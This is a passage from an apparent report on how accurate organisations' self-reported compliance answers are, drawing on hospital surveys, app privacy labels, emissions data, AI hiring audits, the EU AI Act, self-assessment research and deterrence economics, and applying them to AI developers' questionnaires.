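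Death rates are an imprecise test because many patients die however careful the hospital is. In 2017 Shawna Smith, Jennifer Meddings and colleagues used a more direct one. They compared 1,089 hospitals' scores for self-reported practices with the rates of two infections that patients can catch from tubes placed in a vein or the bladder. None of the practices predicted either rate. One practice, involving feedback, was associated with slightly lower odds of a government penalty for harm to patients.

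More than half of the hospitals gave themselves a perfect score on all but one of the practices. This alone makes the survey less useful, because it cannot distinguish between hospitals with the same score. The University of Michigan's *Honesty may not be the best policy for hospital safety grades* gives another reason for the weak results. For hand hygiene, hospitals reported whether they had protocols for washing hands, not how often their staff washed them, so a hospital could truthfully report a perfect score even if its doctors ignored the protocol.

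Hospitals also had a reason to report perfect scores. The survey counted for nearly a quarter of a hospital's overall safety grade, but a hospital that declined to answer still got a grade from public data. Smith and colleagues simulated what would have happened if 1,080 hospitals that declined had answered. If they had scored as low as the bottom tenth of respondents, 54% would have dropped by at least one letter grade. If they had scored at the median, which was already close to perfect, 49% would have gained one. A hospital with real gaps was often better off not answering, so the published scores probably overrepresented hospitals with fewer gaps. Leapfrog was about to change its formula when the study came out.

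None of these researchers inspected a hospital, so they could not tell whether the scores were false. The hospitals may have exaggerated, or they may have honestly reported practices that make little difference to deaths and infections. Either way, the scores are little help to a buyer who wants to know which hospital is safer. Kernisan and colleagues added that the practices could still matter and that a better survey might measure them.

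Answers to Leapfrog's more concrete questions matched measured quality better. Among 1,860 hospitals, those with software for ordering drugs scored 95.2% on the quality of their heart attack care, compared with 92.0% for those without it and 90.1% for those that did not answer. But having the software did not guarantee that it worked well. Leapfrog also runs a test in which staff enter dangerous prescriptions for made-up patients and record whether the software warns them. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* covers 112 hospitals that took the test. All of them would have given the same answer if asked whether they had ordering software, but their scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.97 out of 1, with an average of 0.67. The systems scored 0.98 for catching drugs to which the patient was allergic and 0.31 for catching drugs unsuitable for the patient's age.

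### App privacy labels

Apple's App Store displays a privacy label for each app, in which the developer lists what data the app collects and why. Outsiders can check this self-report unusually well, because anyone with the right tools can run the app and see what data it sends.

In 2022, Koch and colleagues compared the privacy labels of 1,687 iPhone apps with the data the apps sent and found that 16% sent data they had not declared, according to *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023). *Lalaine* (2022) examined the code of 5,102 apps as well as their behaviour and found that 67% of the labels did not match what the apps did. It looked for more kinds of error, such as a label that discloses the collection of a user's location but leaves out one of the purposes. Watching an app's traffic also shows only what it sends during the test, so the 16% is probably too low.

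Two other results look worse for developers but are weaker evidence. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) cites a study of 1,759 apps, which found that 80% of those claiming to collect no data contained at least one tracker library. A tracker library is ready-made code from another company that can gather information about users, but finding it in an app does not prove that it was switched on. A much larger study compared apps' privacy labels with their developers' privacy policies and found possible discrepancies in 88% of the apps that had both. Because labels and policies are both self-reports, this comparison can show that they disagree but not which is wrong.

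It is hard to tell how much of the mismatch was confusion and how much was concealment. Developers have a motive to conceal, since disclosing on a label that an app collects sensitive data reduces demand for it. Most of the mismatches in the study of 5,102 apps were also omissions, whereas developers who were merely confused by the form might be expected to declare too much about as often as too little. But developers who had added another company's code without knowing what it collects would also be expected to omit data, and their apps' network traffic would look the same as if they had concealed it deliberately.

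AI developers can make the same kind of honest mistake about what their cloud providers, data suppliers and contractors do with users' data.

### Toxic emissions

More than 21,000 industrial facilities in the US report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database that Congress created in 1986. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared these reports with readings from government air monitors. Plants had reported large drops in their emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar reductions. This suggests that some reports were inaccurate, but a monitor picks up pollution from every source nearby, including traffic, so it cannot show which plant reported wrongly.

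They also tested the numbers themselves. In many large collections of figures that range from very small to very large, low first digits are much more common than high ones. Benford's law gives the expected share of figures that begin with the digit *d*:

share = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

About 30% of the figures should begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. People who make up numbers, or guess and round them, tend not to reproduce this pattern. The monitor readings had more low first digits than high ones, so accurate reports should have had more as well. The reports for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not follow the pattern, and de Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were probably not giving accurate estimates.

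Reports across the whole inventory do follow Benford's law, which is evidence against widespread invention of figures. But the test would miss a consistent understatement. If every plant reported half of its true emissions, the first digits would still follow the law, because multiplying every figure by the same number doesn't change the pattern.

Some errors make a company look worse than it is. ProPublica investigated a Boeing plant in Portland, Oregon, that had reported releasing 1,954 pounds of chromium compounds in 2016, up from 164 pounds the year before. The Environmental Protection Agency assumed that a fifth of this, about 390 pounds, was hexavalent chromium, which causes cancer. That amount made the area look like one of the most dangerous in the country. Boeing had correctly told Oregon's own regulator that the figure was 0.53 pounds. For the federal report, the company had counted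 the chromium materials it bought, most of which had ended up on aircraft or in pollution filters.

ProPublica then tried to contact the 200 facilities that seemed to pose the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 that replied, 29% said their reports contained errors, many of them trivial, such as a number in the wrong box. The other 71% only had to confirm their own figures. Choosing the facilities with the highest apparent risk also favours those that had overstated their emissions, so the 29% is not an error rate for the whole inventory.

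These mistakes are easy to make because few plants measure what leaves their chimneys. The EPA lets them estimate it, often with decades-old formulas. Its staff question some reports, and EPA guidance shows that they focus on facilities with the largest releases or the largest changes from the previous year. A plant that understates its emissions by the same proportion every year is unlikely to stand out. Boeing's figures did stand out, but when the EPA asked about them, the plant replied that they were accurate, and the agency apparently did not pursue the matter further.

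### What makes the gap larger

These percentages cannot be compared across industries because an unreported fall and an incomplete privacy label are different kinds of error. Comparisons within one industry are more helpful.

Respondents are inaccurate when they don't know the answer and can't easily find it. Nursing homes reported 94% of the recent falls that residents had before moving in but only 41% of the older ones, although nobody would have blamed the homes for either. Boeing's mistake also came from ignorance, and it damaged the company. A compliance officer at an AI developer faces a similar problem when finding out whether every copy of the model weights is behind the same access controls. However, software keeps records automatically, unlike chimneys, so a developer has less excuse for guessing.

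The consequences of an answer also matter. Nursing homes reported a smaller share of the falls that could count against them, and for-profit homes failed to report 45% of serious falls, compared with 33% at government-run homes. But the share of unreported falls varied much more by location than by type of owner, from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC. The same federal ratings apply everywhere, so money does not explain all of the variation. HHS OIG suggests that some states may train or inspect homes better.

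The stakes in AI questionnaires are often high, because answering yes can win a developer a contract or satisfy a regulator. Any scheme that turns the answers into a grade should avoid Leapfrog's mistake of making it safer not to answer than to admit a gap.

Checking self-reports seems to make them more accurate. Oregon required Boeing to show its calculations and got a figure that five outside scientists could confirm, while the EPA asked for less and got one that was wrong by a factor of hundreds. Digit tests also suggest that reports of lead emissions became more accurate after the EPA introduced a major rule on lead in 2001, according to *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014). Neither case is a controlled test, because neither regulator chose at random whom to check. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat provides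 stronger evidence because it used random assignment.

In most of these respects, AI questionnaires resemble the cases where self-reports were less accurate. Buyers cannot see the controls described in the answers, and the OECD does not verify the Hiroshima reports. Many of the questions also cover only whether a policy exists, as Leapfrog's did for hand washing.

AI developers also have no equivalent of the hospital bill, a record that someone else keeps for their own reasons and that covers the whole industry. For some answers, there is a partial substitute. If a developer says that an outside firm tested its latest model, there should be a contract, an invoice and a firm that can confirm it did the work. A claim that the company takes security seriously can't be checked this way, so a buyer with little time should focus on claims that can.

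## Honest error: unclear questions and overconfident answers

Some errors occur before a company answers any questions, when it decides whether the questionnaire applies to it. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, leaves employers to decide whether they are covered. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the tool for race and sex bias every year, post the results on their website and notify applicants.

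The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law can therefore cover one employer but not another that uses the same software. If the software's score counts for 40% of a hiring decision and an interview for another 40%, the employer is not covered, but it would be if the score counted for 45% and the interview for 35%. Few recruiters weigh candidates so precisely, so an employer could easily make an honest mistake about whether the law applies to it.

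### Deciding whether the rules apply

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers confirmed 18 audits and 13 notices. An outsider who finds nothing cannot tell whether the employer had anything to post, so they do not conclude that about 95% of the employers broke the law. They call this situation "null compliance" and give seven possible explanations. The second column below is a rough reading of each.

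| Why an outsider finds nothing | What kind of error it would be |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | None |
| It decided that the law does not cover its tool | None if it is right, and an honest or a convenient error if it is wrong |
| It has not heard of the law | Honest error |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Lateness, with nothing concealed |
| It sends notices to applicants by email or post | None, since the law allows this |
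| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Carelessness or concealment |
| It had the audit done and chose not to post it | Deliberate omission |

Twenty-three of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails said that the law did not apply to them, and some may well have been right. Another employer may have done more than the law required, since it posted an audit along with a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

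Evidence also suggests that some of the silence was deliberate. Auditors measure bias with an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. By convention, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination in US employment law. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but posting a low one could lead to a lawsuit under other laws. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

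Gerchick et al. (2025) later counted 44 audit reports by November 2024, from only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. It is still unclear why they found none from the other 98%.

The EU's AI Act also begins with a self-assessment. Apart from outright bans, its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those for certain listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and some that are part of regulated products, such as machinery or medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the provider (the company that supplies the system) decides whether its system is high-risk, under the supervision of national authorities.

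A provider can conclude that a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest changes, lists these as performing a narrow procedural task, improving work that a person has already finished, detecting patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, and doing preparatory work for a later assessment. Systems that profile people never qualify. Putting job applications in date order is clearly procedural, but summarising them is harder to classify because a summary might omit a detail that would have earned the applicant an interview.

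In November 2025 the Commission proposed that providers using this exemption should no longer have to register their systems, but the Council and Parliament refused. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, still requires these providers to document their reasoning before they sell the system, add a simplified entry to an EU database, and show authorities the reasoning if asked. It also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems by about a year or more, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Commission's guidelines were still a draft in late July, so there is little experience yet of how well providers classify their systems.

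The database partly solves the problem seen in New York, where an employer that exempts itself leaves no record. A provider that exempts itself leaves an entry that others can find and question. But the registration duty covers only systems that have a listed use and meet one of the four conditions. If a provider wrongly believes that its system has no listed use, or is not AI at all, the system will not appear in the database.

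The 2026 law also gives more weight to the provider's own description. An AI system now has a "safety function" only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. This excludes systems meant only for convenience or better performance. The draft guidelines limit how far a provider can rely on labels. According to Paul, Weiss, a component whose failure would endanger people can still count as a safety component even if the provider calls it a "performance optimiser". A provider of a general-purpose system also can't avoid high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them in its marketing. A buyer can check for the same kind of mismatch in a few minutes by comparing the developer's sales pages with its questionnaire.

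### How the wording of a question produces wrong answers

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, asked 78 employees of a large industrial company to classify AI systems under the AI Act, using a web tool that turned the Act's rules into 11 questions. Two legal experts had checked the questions. Researchers watched the first 11 participants classify systems from their own work. Many struggled with terms such as "safety component", which the EU's machinery rules define differently from the Act, and some could not tell whether their software counted as an AI system.

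Several respondents also misread the question about prohibited uses. The question was about the system's intended use, but they considered how someone could misuse it, and often chose the wrong category as a result. This mistake makes a lawful system look like a banned one, so it was probably not deliberate.

The other 67 participants used the tool alone, and 21 of them had difficulty with particular questions. Nine singled out the question of whether any of about 20 other EU laws required an outside assessment of their product. The tool offered an expert's contact details, but only six people looked at them, so at least 15 of the 21 went on without that help. The study did not measure how many people ended up with the wrong classification.

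Much shorter questions can cause the same trouble. "Do you test for bias?" seems clear, but a developer could honestly say yes because it tested last year's model, because it tests its chatbot but not its hiring product, or because its engineers once read through fifty answers and noticed nothing wrong. A buyer of software that screens job applications could ask this instead:

> When did you last compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity for version 3.2 of the screening system you supply to us? What was the lowest impact ratio, and was it below 0.8? List any groups you left out, and attach the test report. If you have not tested this version, answer "not tested". If you do not know, say who would.

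| What the new question adds | The honest but misleading yes it prevents |
|---|---|
| A named system and version | The developer tested a different product, or a model it has since replaced |
| A date | It ran one test years ago, or plans to run one |
| A measure and a threshold | It looked at some outputs and formed an impression |
| A list of the groups left out | It calculated ratios only for the largest groups |
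| The test report | The person answering is relying on a colleague's memory |
| "Not tested" and "do not know" | Someone unsure of the answer picks yes because no other option fits |

The list of omitted groups matters because a developer that reports a lowest ratio of 0.85 may not have calculated the worst one. The New York audits left out 20% of the impact ratios, usually because a group made up less than 2% of the data, an omission the city's rules allow. Most of the missing ratios were for indigenous groups.

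Narrow questions have drawbacks. A system can pass this one and still discriminate by age or disability, so the buyer also needs an open question about what else the developer has tested. Naming a threshold also gives developers a target. And the Australian question bank described earlier has 245 questions, and nobody will answer that many at this length. A buyer could use the detailed form only for the five or ten controls that matter most.

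A precise question also has to be put to someone who knows the answer. In *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024) criticise many existing questionnaires for leaving terms undefined and scoring unclear. They surveyed 1,000 large organisations with their own questionnaire, but only senior executives could respond. These executives had to say whether technical measures, such as defences against inputs designed to make a model fail, were fully in operation. An executive who approved the budget for such a defence may sincerely believe it is running when it is not.

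An honest failure to notice a risk could also raise a company's score. Reuel and colleagues asked only about measures against the risks that a respondent had marked as relevant, and averaged the results. A company that recognised one risk and had every listed measure against it would score 100, while a company that recognised eight risks and had most of the measures against each would score less.

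### When careful assessors disagree

If two careful people can score the same system differently, a developer whose score differs from an inspector's has not necessarily done anything wrong. In New York, for example, the city agency that enforces Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law, reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these potential problems concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

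The two reviews probably differed in effort as well as judgement. The city agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology experts. The Comptroller's 17 cases are still only potential violations, because the agency declined to investigate them all fully and says there is no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Measuring how much assessors disagree when they use the same method requires several people to score the same systems with the same tool.

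*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports a small test in which two assessors separately scored 15 security controls, from 0 to 3, in each of two open-source projects, KServe and vLLM, which companies use to run AI models. Both assessors had the same scoring guide, frozen copies of the code and list of files that counted as evidence. They gave identical scores in 18 of 30 cases, or 60%.

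Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two assessors agreed 60% of the time, and they would have agreed 32% of the time by chance, given how often each used each score. That gives a kappa of (0.60 − 0.32) ÷ (1 − 0.32), or 0.41, which researchers usually call moderate.

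The two assessors disagreed on 12 scores, by a single point in all but one case. The exception was KServe's scanning for security flaws, which one assessor scored 0 and the other scored 2. They disagreed most often where a project's documentation described a control but no file showed it in operation. They settled unclear cases by keeping the lower score.

The totals hid much of this disagreement. Both assessors gave vLLM 12 points out of 45 although they disagreed on four of its 15 controls, so a buyer who compared only those totals would have thought they agreed completely. Their totals for KServe were 16 and 19.

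Agreement can be much higher when each judgement is narrower. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a system that lets AI agents make payments, eight people answered 21 specific questions about each threat, and the researchers calculated its overall severity from their answers. The result matched a reference rating in 111 of 120 cases. Severity came in a few broad bands, which makes matching easier, and everyone had practised on two examples first.

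Clearer questions help less when experts disagree about what good work is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the safety of AI responses about mental health. For every quality they judged, the reliability of a single expert's ratings was below 0.40, where 1 is perfect. It was only 0.09 for whether a response kept to proper boundaries and gave ethical disclaimers. The experts held different views about what an AI should do for someone in distress, so one consistently scored high where another scored low. People inside a single company would face the same problem with a question such as "Is your chatbot safe for vulnerable users?"

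Assessors can also differ in how strict they are. In *ROBoto2* (2025), two reviewers judged 20 clinical trials with the same tool, and one tended to see "some concerns" where the other saw low risk. They discovered this when they met and compared their answers. A company whose departments fill in a questionnaire separately could first have them assess a few shared examples and compare their answers.

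These studies are small, and most did not involve companies scoring themselves, but they suggest how much disagreement to expect between honest people. A one-point difference on a four-point scale is ordinary, especially when the evidence is a written description. The 280-point gap at the defence supplier LOGZONE is far outside that range.

### How well people judge their own performance

A respondent who understands every question may still overrate the company's work. Optimism bias is a sincere tendency to judge one's own performance or prospects as better than they are. Psychologists have long compared people's ratings of their own abilities with test results, grades and supervisors' evaluations.

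In *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (2014), Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan combined 22 earlier reviews that compared people's ratings of their own abilities with their performance, in areas ranging from languages and sport to medical skills. The average correlation was 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The individual reviews' results ranged from 0.09 to 0.63.

A correlation can be turned into the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher self-rating is actually better. If both measures follow a bell curve, the formula, with the angle in radians, is:

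chance = ½ + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

With *r* = 0.29, the chance is 59%. Choosing the person with the higher self-rating is therefore only slightly better than tossing a coin.

Some of this weakness comes from the tests, because an unreliable test cannot correlate strongly with anything. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the self-ratings and the tests each had a reliability of 0.7, the corrected correlation would be 0.29 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.41, which would raise the chance of picking the better person to about 64%.

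Training and experience do not reliably make self-assessments accurate. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis et al., 2006) reviewed 17 studies, which included 20 comparisons between doctors' self-assessments and an outside measure. In seven comparisons, doctors who rated themselves higher did better. In the other 13, there was little or no relationship, or they did worse. Several studies found that the least skilled doctors and the most confident ones assessed themselves least accurately.

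That last finding resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, the popular idea that the least competent people are the least aware of their incompetence. In Justin Kruger and David Dunning's original paper, *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), the lowest-scoring quarter of participants on average did better than 12% of people but thought they had done better than 62%.

Critics point out that the same pattern would appear even if nobody had any insight into their own ability. If everyone guessed that they were better than 62% of people, the bottom quarter would overestimate themselves by almost 50 points, because they are better than only 12.5% on average. The top quarter, who are better than 87.5% on average, would underestimate themselves by about 25 points. The weakest people would make the largest errors, although they would know no less about themselves than anyone else.

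Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) tested for the effect using methods that avoid this problem. They asked 929 people to estimate their own intelligence and then take a test, and found no sign that low scorers' estimates were less accurate in the way the theory predicts. But Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths (2021) ran larger online experiments and found some evidence that weak performers are worse at telling whether they have answered a question correctly.

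The dispute has limited importance for someone reading a questionnaire, because under either account developers with poor controls will tend to rate themselves too highly. The critique undermines only the explanation that they do so because they are poor at judging themselves, and with it the hope that a developer with good controls can be trusted to know how good those controls are.

### From individuals to organisations

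The people in these studies were rating their own abilities, whereas many questions in an AI developer's questionnaire ask for facts. Zell and Krizan found that self-ratings were more accurate when they were specific and when the task was objective, familiar or simple. "Do the access logs cover every server that holds the model weights?" should therefore get a more accurate answer than "How mature is your access management, from 1 to 5?" A company can also look up these facts in its records, which people estimating their own intelligence can't do.

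Having more colleagues score the same questions has limited benefit. They read the same policies and sit in the same meetings, so their errors tend to be alike. Averaging five people's scores would reduce the typical error by 55% if their errors were independent, but by only about 18% if the errors had a correlation of 0.6. Averaging does nothing to correct a mistake everyone shares, such as the false belief that another team reviews the logs.

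Organisations can be overconfident. Among US defence suppliers, most of those with the weakest compliance said that their scores would survive a review. How strongly AI developers' maturity scores correlate with their actual controls is unknown. If the correlation were close to the 0.29 for individuals, and a developer rated itself far above average, we should expect its actual controls to be only about 29% as far above average. This is a reason to discount very high scores even from a developer that nobody suspects of lying.

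### Signs that separate error from intent

Honest mistakes should sometimes work against the person who makes them. When the two assessors of KServe and vLLM disagreed, the second gave the higher score seven times and the lower score five times, roughly the split one would expect from people with nothing to gain. The employees who classified lawful systems as prohibited also gained nothing from their mistake. If a developer's errors include failing to claim controls it has, carelessness or confusion is a more likely explanation than a plan to deceive.

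Errors are more suspicious when they all favour the developer, but less so than a simple probability calculation implies. If eight errors were independent and each equally likely to go either way, the chance of all eight favouring the developer would be 1 in 256. But one misunderstanding can produce all eight. A respondent who thinks "encrypted" covers data moving between servers, when the form means data stored on them, will make the same mistake for every system. It therefore makes more sense to count the causes of the errors than the wrong answers. A developer with hardly any of the controls also has little chance to err against itself, because that would mean failing to report a control it has.

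Questions with nothing at stake provide a useful comparison, as the question about falls before a resident moved in did for nursing homes. A buyer could ask, for example, when the developer last updated its list of AI systems or which team maintains it. If those answers are as unreliable as the ones about security, the developer probably filled in the whole form badly. If the only wrong answers are ones that could lose the developer a contract, confusion is a less likely explanation, although security questions are also harder.

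The date of an explanation matters too. A developer that wrote down, before anyone asked, why it thought a question did not apply has shown that it at least considered the question. The EU's documentation rule produces this kind of record. An explanation first given after an inspector finds the gap may be true, but a developer that was hiding something would also offer one.

Perhaps the best sign of whether an error was honest is what the developer does after learning of it. The defence supplier MORSECORP, for example, left its score uncorrected for months after its own consultant had found it far too high. A buyer can run a similar test by returning a doubtful answer with a more precise question. Someone who misunderstood the first version can then easily correct the answer, and will usually be able to explain what they thought the question meant.

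## Strategic reporting: what a developer gains by overstating and what it risks

Strategic reporting is overstating, understating or omitting something because doing so benefits the developer. For example, a developer might know which of its controls are missing and still report that they are in place. How often misreporting benefits the developer depends on what it stands to gain and how likely someone is to find out.

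### Claims that nobody can check

Economists call a claim cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and the listener cannot verify it. Many "yes" answers on a risk questionnaire come close to this. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and sends a message to a receiver, whose decision affects them both. The more similar their preferences are, the more the receiver can learn from the message. The sender can simply tell the truth if they want the same thing, but the message is worthless if their interests are directly opposed, which economists call babbling (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Cheap Talk*, 2024).

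Between these extremes, a developer can report honestly only in broad bands. Suppose developers' true security scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer wants the buyer to think its score is 10 points higher than it is. The buyer couldn't trust exact scores, because every developer would add 10. But developers would report honestly if the only options were "weak" for scores below 30 and "strong" for the rest. The buyer would treat a weak developer as a 15 and a strong one as a 65, the middle of each band. A developer at 25 wants to pass for 35, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it reports "weak". A developer at 35 wants to pass for 45, which is closer to 65, so it reports "strong".

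With *b* for the number of points by which developers want to be overrated, the largest possible number of bands, *N*, is the highest whole number for which:

*N*(*N* − 1) < 50 ÷ *b*

| How far developers want to be overrated | Most bands that honest answers can support | Scores in the top band |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5 | 64 to 100 |
| 5 points | 3 | 47 to 100 |
| 10 points | 2 | 30 to 100 |
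| 25 points or more | 1 (the answer says nothing) | 0 to 100 |

A maturity score from 1 to 5 therefore distinguishes five levels of maturity only if developers want to be overrated by less than 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. Even then, the top level covers more than a third of the range, so the highest scores are the least precise.

The real situation is often worse than in the model, which assumes that a developer doesn't want the buyer to overrate it by too much. That assumption is reasonable if the two will run a system together and share the losses from a failure. But a developer that only wants the contract wants the buyer to think as highly of it as possible, whatever the truth, so it says "strong" in every case.

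Developers usually have something to lose by lying, though, so most questionnaires are not pure cheap talk. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cases where the sender loses nothing by lying to cases where the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. A signed attestation moves an answer some way towards the second end, and server logs move it further.

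### Why silence should count as bad news

The theory of provable claims goes back to separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. An example with three developers illustrates their argument, known as unravelling. Developer A has 90 of 100 controls in place, B has 60 and C has 30. Each can prove its figure at no cost or say nothing, and buyers value a silent developer at the average of all the developers that might be silent.

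| Who has disclosed so far | What buyers expect of a silent developer | Who gains by disclosing next |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60, the average of all three | A, which has 90 |
| A | 45, the average of B and C | B, which has 60 |
| A and B | 30, because only C is left | Nobody |

Once developer A has disclosed, B would look worse than it is if it stayed silent, so it discloses too. C can then stay silent, but buyers will infer that it is the worst of the three. If this held in practice, nobody would need to force developers to publish anything they could prove.

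The argument fails if proof is expensive. If an outside audit cost B the equivalent of 20 points, disclosing would leave it with 40, less than the 45 it gets by staying silent. B and C would then both stay silent, and a buyer who assumed the worst would underrate B. The argument also assumes that developers know their own figures, and many don't.

Buyers may also not be suspicious enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a game in which one player held private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. Players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts. But many of those who received nothing did not infer that the information was unfavourable, at least without repeated feedback. Players with unfavourable information predicted this correctly on average, and how much they withheld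 depended closely on their predictions.

In the example above, suppose 40% of buyers assume that a silent developer is average and value it at 60, while the rest correctly value it at 30. On average, buyers then value C at 42 if it says nothing and 30 if it is honest. A hospital that buys one AI system every few years and never learns which answers were false gets little feedback that might make it more suspicious. It can protect itself by announcing beforehand that it will treat a blank as a no, and by offering a separate box for "does not apply".

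### Who buys trust seals

When a developer can earn a mark of trust without proving much, the least trustworthy developers may want it most. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, found this pattern among websites. TRUSTe, then the best-known seller of privacy seals, relied mainly on applicants' own assessments. Edelman compared TRUSTe's members with other popular websites, using data from SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board he served on. SiteAdvisor's software signed up to each site with a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed each site's programs on a test machine and checked for spyware.

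Of 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal, 5.4% failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5% of about 528,000 sites without it. In the first section's terms, the seal had a likelihood ratio of about 0.45, so a visitor who saw it should have trusted the site slightly less. The pattern held when Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Neither fact shows how the sites behaved after certification. A better defence is that TRUSTe certified privacy practices and SiteAdvisor mostly tested for other things, although visitors probably took the seal as a general sign of honesty. TRUSTe also reported that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member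 to change anything.

Edelman suggests that worthless seals can survive because some people are slow to learn to ignore them, which lets later members exploit the reputation that good early members built. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's tests, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 did. He had to judge the early members by their later behaviour, because SiteAdvisor had no data from 1998.

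BBBOnLine's stricter seal did better. BBBOnLine examined applicants in detail, and only three of its 287 members in the data failed, though that is too few to show a statistically reliable difference from uncertified sites. The checks also made the scheme slow, and it had few members when it closed to new applicants. Any AI label that a developer can earn by filling in a form could prove as unreliable as TRUSTe's seal.

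### When overstating pays

A developer that cares only about money will compare what it gains from a false answer with what it expects to lose. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, use this condition, which they take from earlier work by the economist Gary Becker. Overstating pays when:

gain > chance of detection × total penalty

The total penalty is everything the developer loses if caught, including the gain itself if it must forfeit that. If the total penalty is three times the gain, the expected penalty equals the gain when the chance of detection is one in three. If detection is less likely than that, a developer without scruples has an incentive to lie. If the penalty is ten times the gain, the break-even chance of detection falls to one in ten.

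Detecting a false answer is hard because it takes several steps. If a buyer checks one answer in five, detects half of the false answers it checks, and can prove half of those it detects, a false answer has a 5% chance of being proven false. To deter false answers, the penalty would have to be 20 times the gain. A small company may not have that much to lose. If a start-up with $5 million in assets can make $3 million from a false answer, no fine will deter it unless the chance of being proven false reaches 60%.

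Overstating can also damage a developer's reputation. Public exposure can be more likely than a legal penalty, because a newspaper can publish a former employee's account on less evidence than a court would need. For a developer that sells mainly to hospitals and banks, losing their trust could cost far more than a fine. But the risk of this damage deters only companies that expect to be around long enough to suffer it, and only if customers would hear about the false answer and care. A firm that hopes to sell itself within a year has much less at stake.

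Personal liability matters because the people who fill in the form have different incentives from the company. A sales director might earn a $50,000 bonus from a contract that brings the company $5 million in profit. The company would pay any fine, and the director may have left by then. If the director personally stood to lose $500,000, a one-in-ten chance of detection would cancel out the bonus. But people who are personally liable will want answers that nobody can prove wrong, so they may replace "we encrypt all copies of the weights" with "we take appropriate measures to protect the weights".

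### The False Claims Act

The defence suppliers MORSECORP and LOGZONE reached their settlements under the US False Claims Act. Under the act, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026) presents LOGZONE's case as a sign that the Justice Department will pursue false self-scores even when the sums are fairly small.

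Because the law multiplies the government's loss and not the company's gain, its deterrent effect varies widely. Suppose a contract is worth $10 million, of which $1 million is profit. If a court treats the whole price as the government's loss, the company owes $30 million, and even a 1-in-30 chance of detection cancels out the profit. If the court decides that the government got a working product worth only $200,000 less than it paid, the company owes $600,000 plus the penalties for each claim, and might still make a profit even if it were certain to be caught.

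The U.S. Code (2010) defines "knowingly" as actual knowledge, or deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of whether the information is true. Weil's *Understanding the False Claims Act*, a law firm's guide, adds that the government does not have to prove an intent to defraud. An honest mistake by a compliance officer who asked the right engineer does not meet this definition. But an officer who answers yes to 60 security questions in an afternoon without asking anyone may well be reckless, and one who tells the engineers not to put their doubts in writing seems deliberately ignorant.

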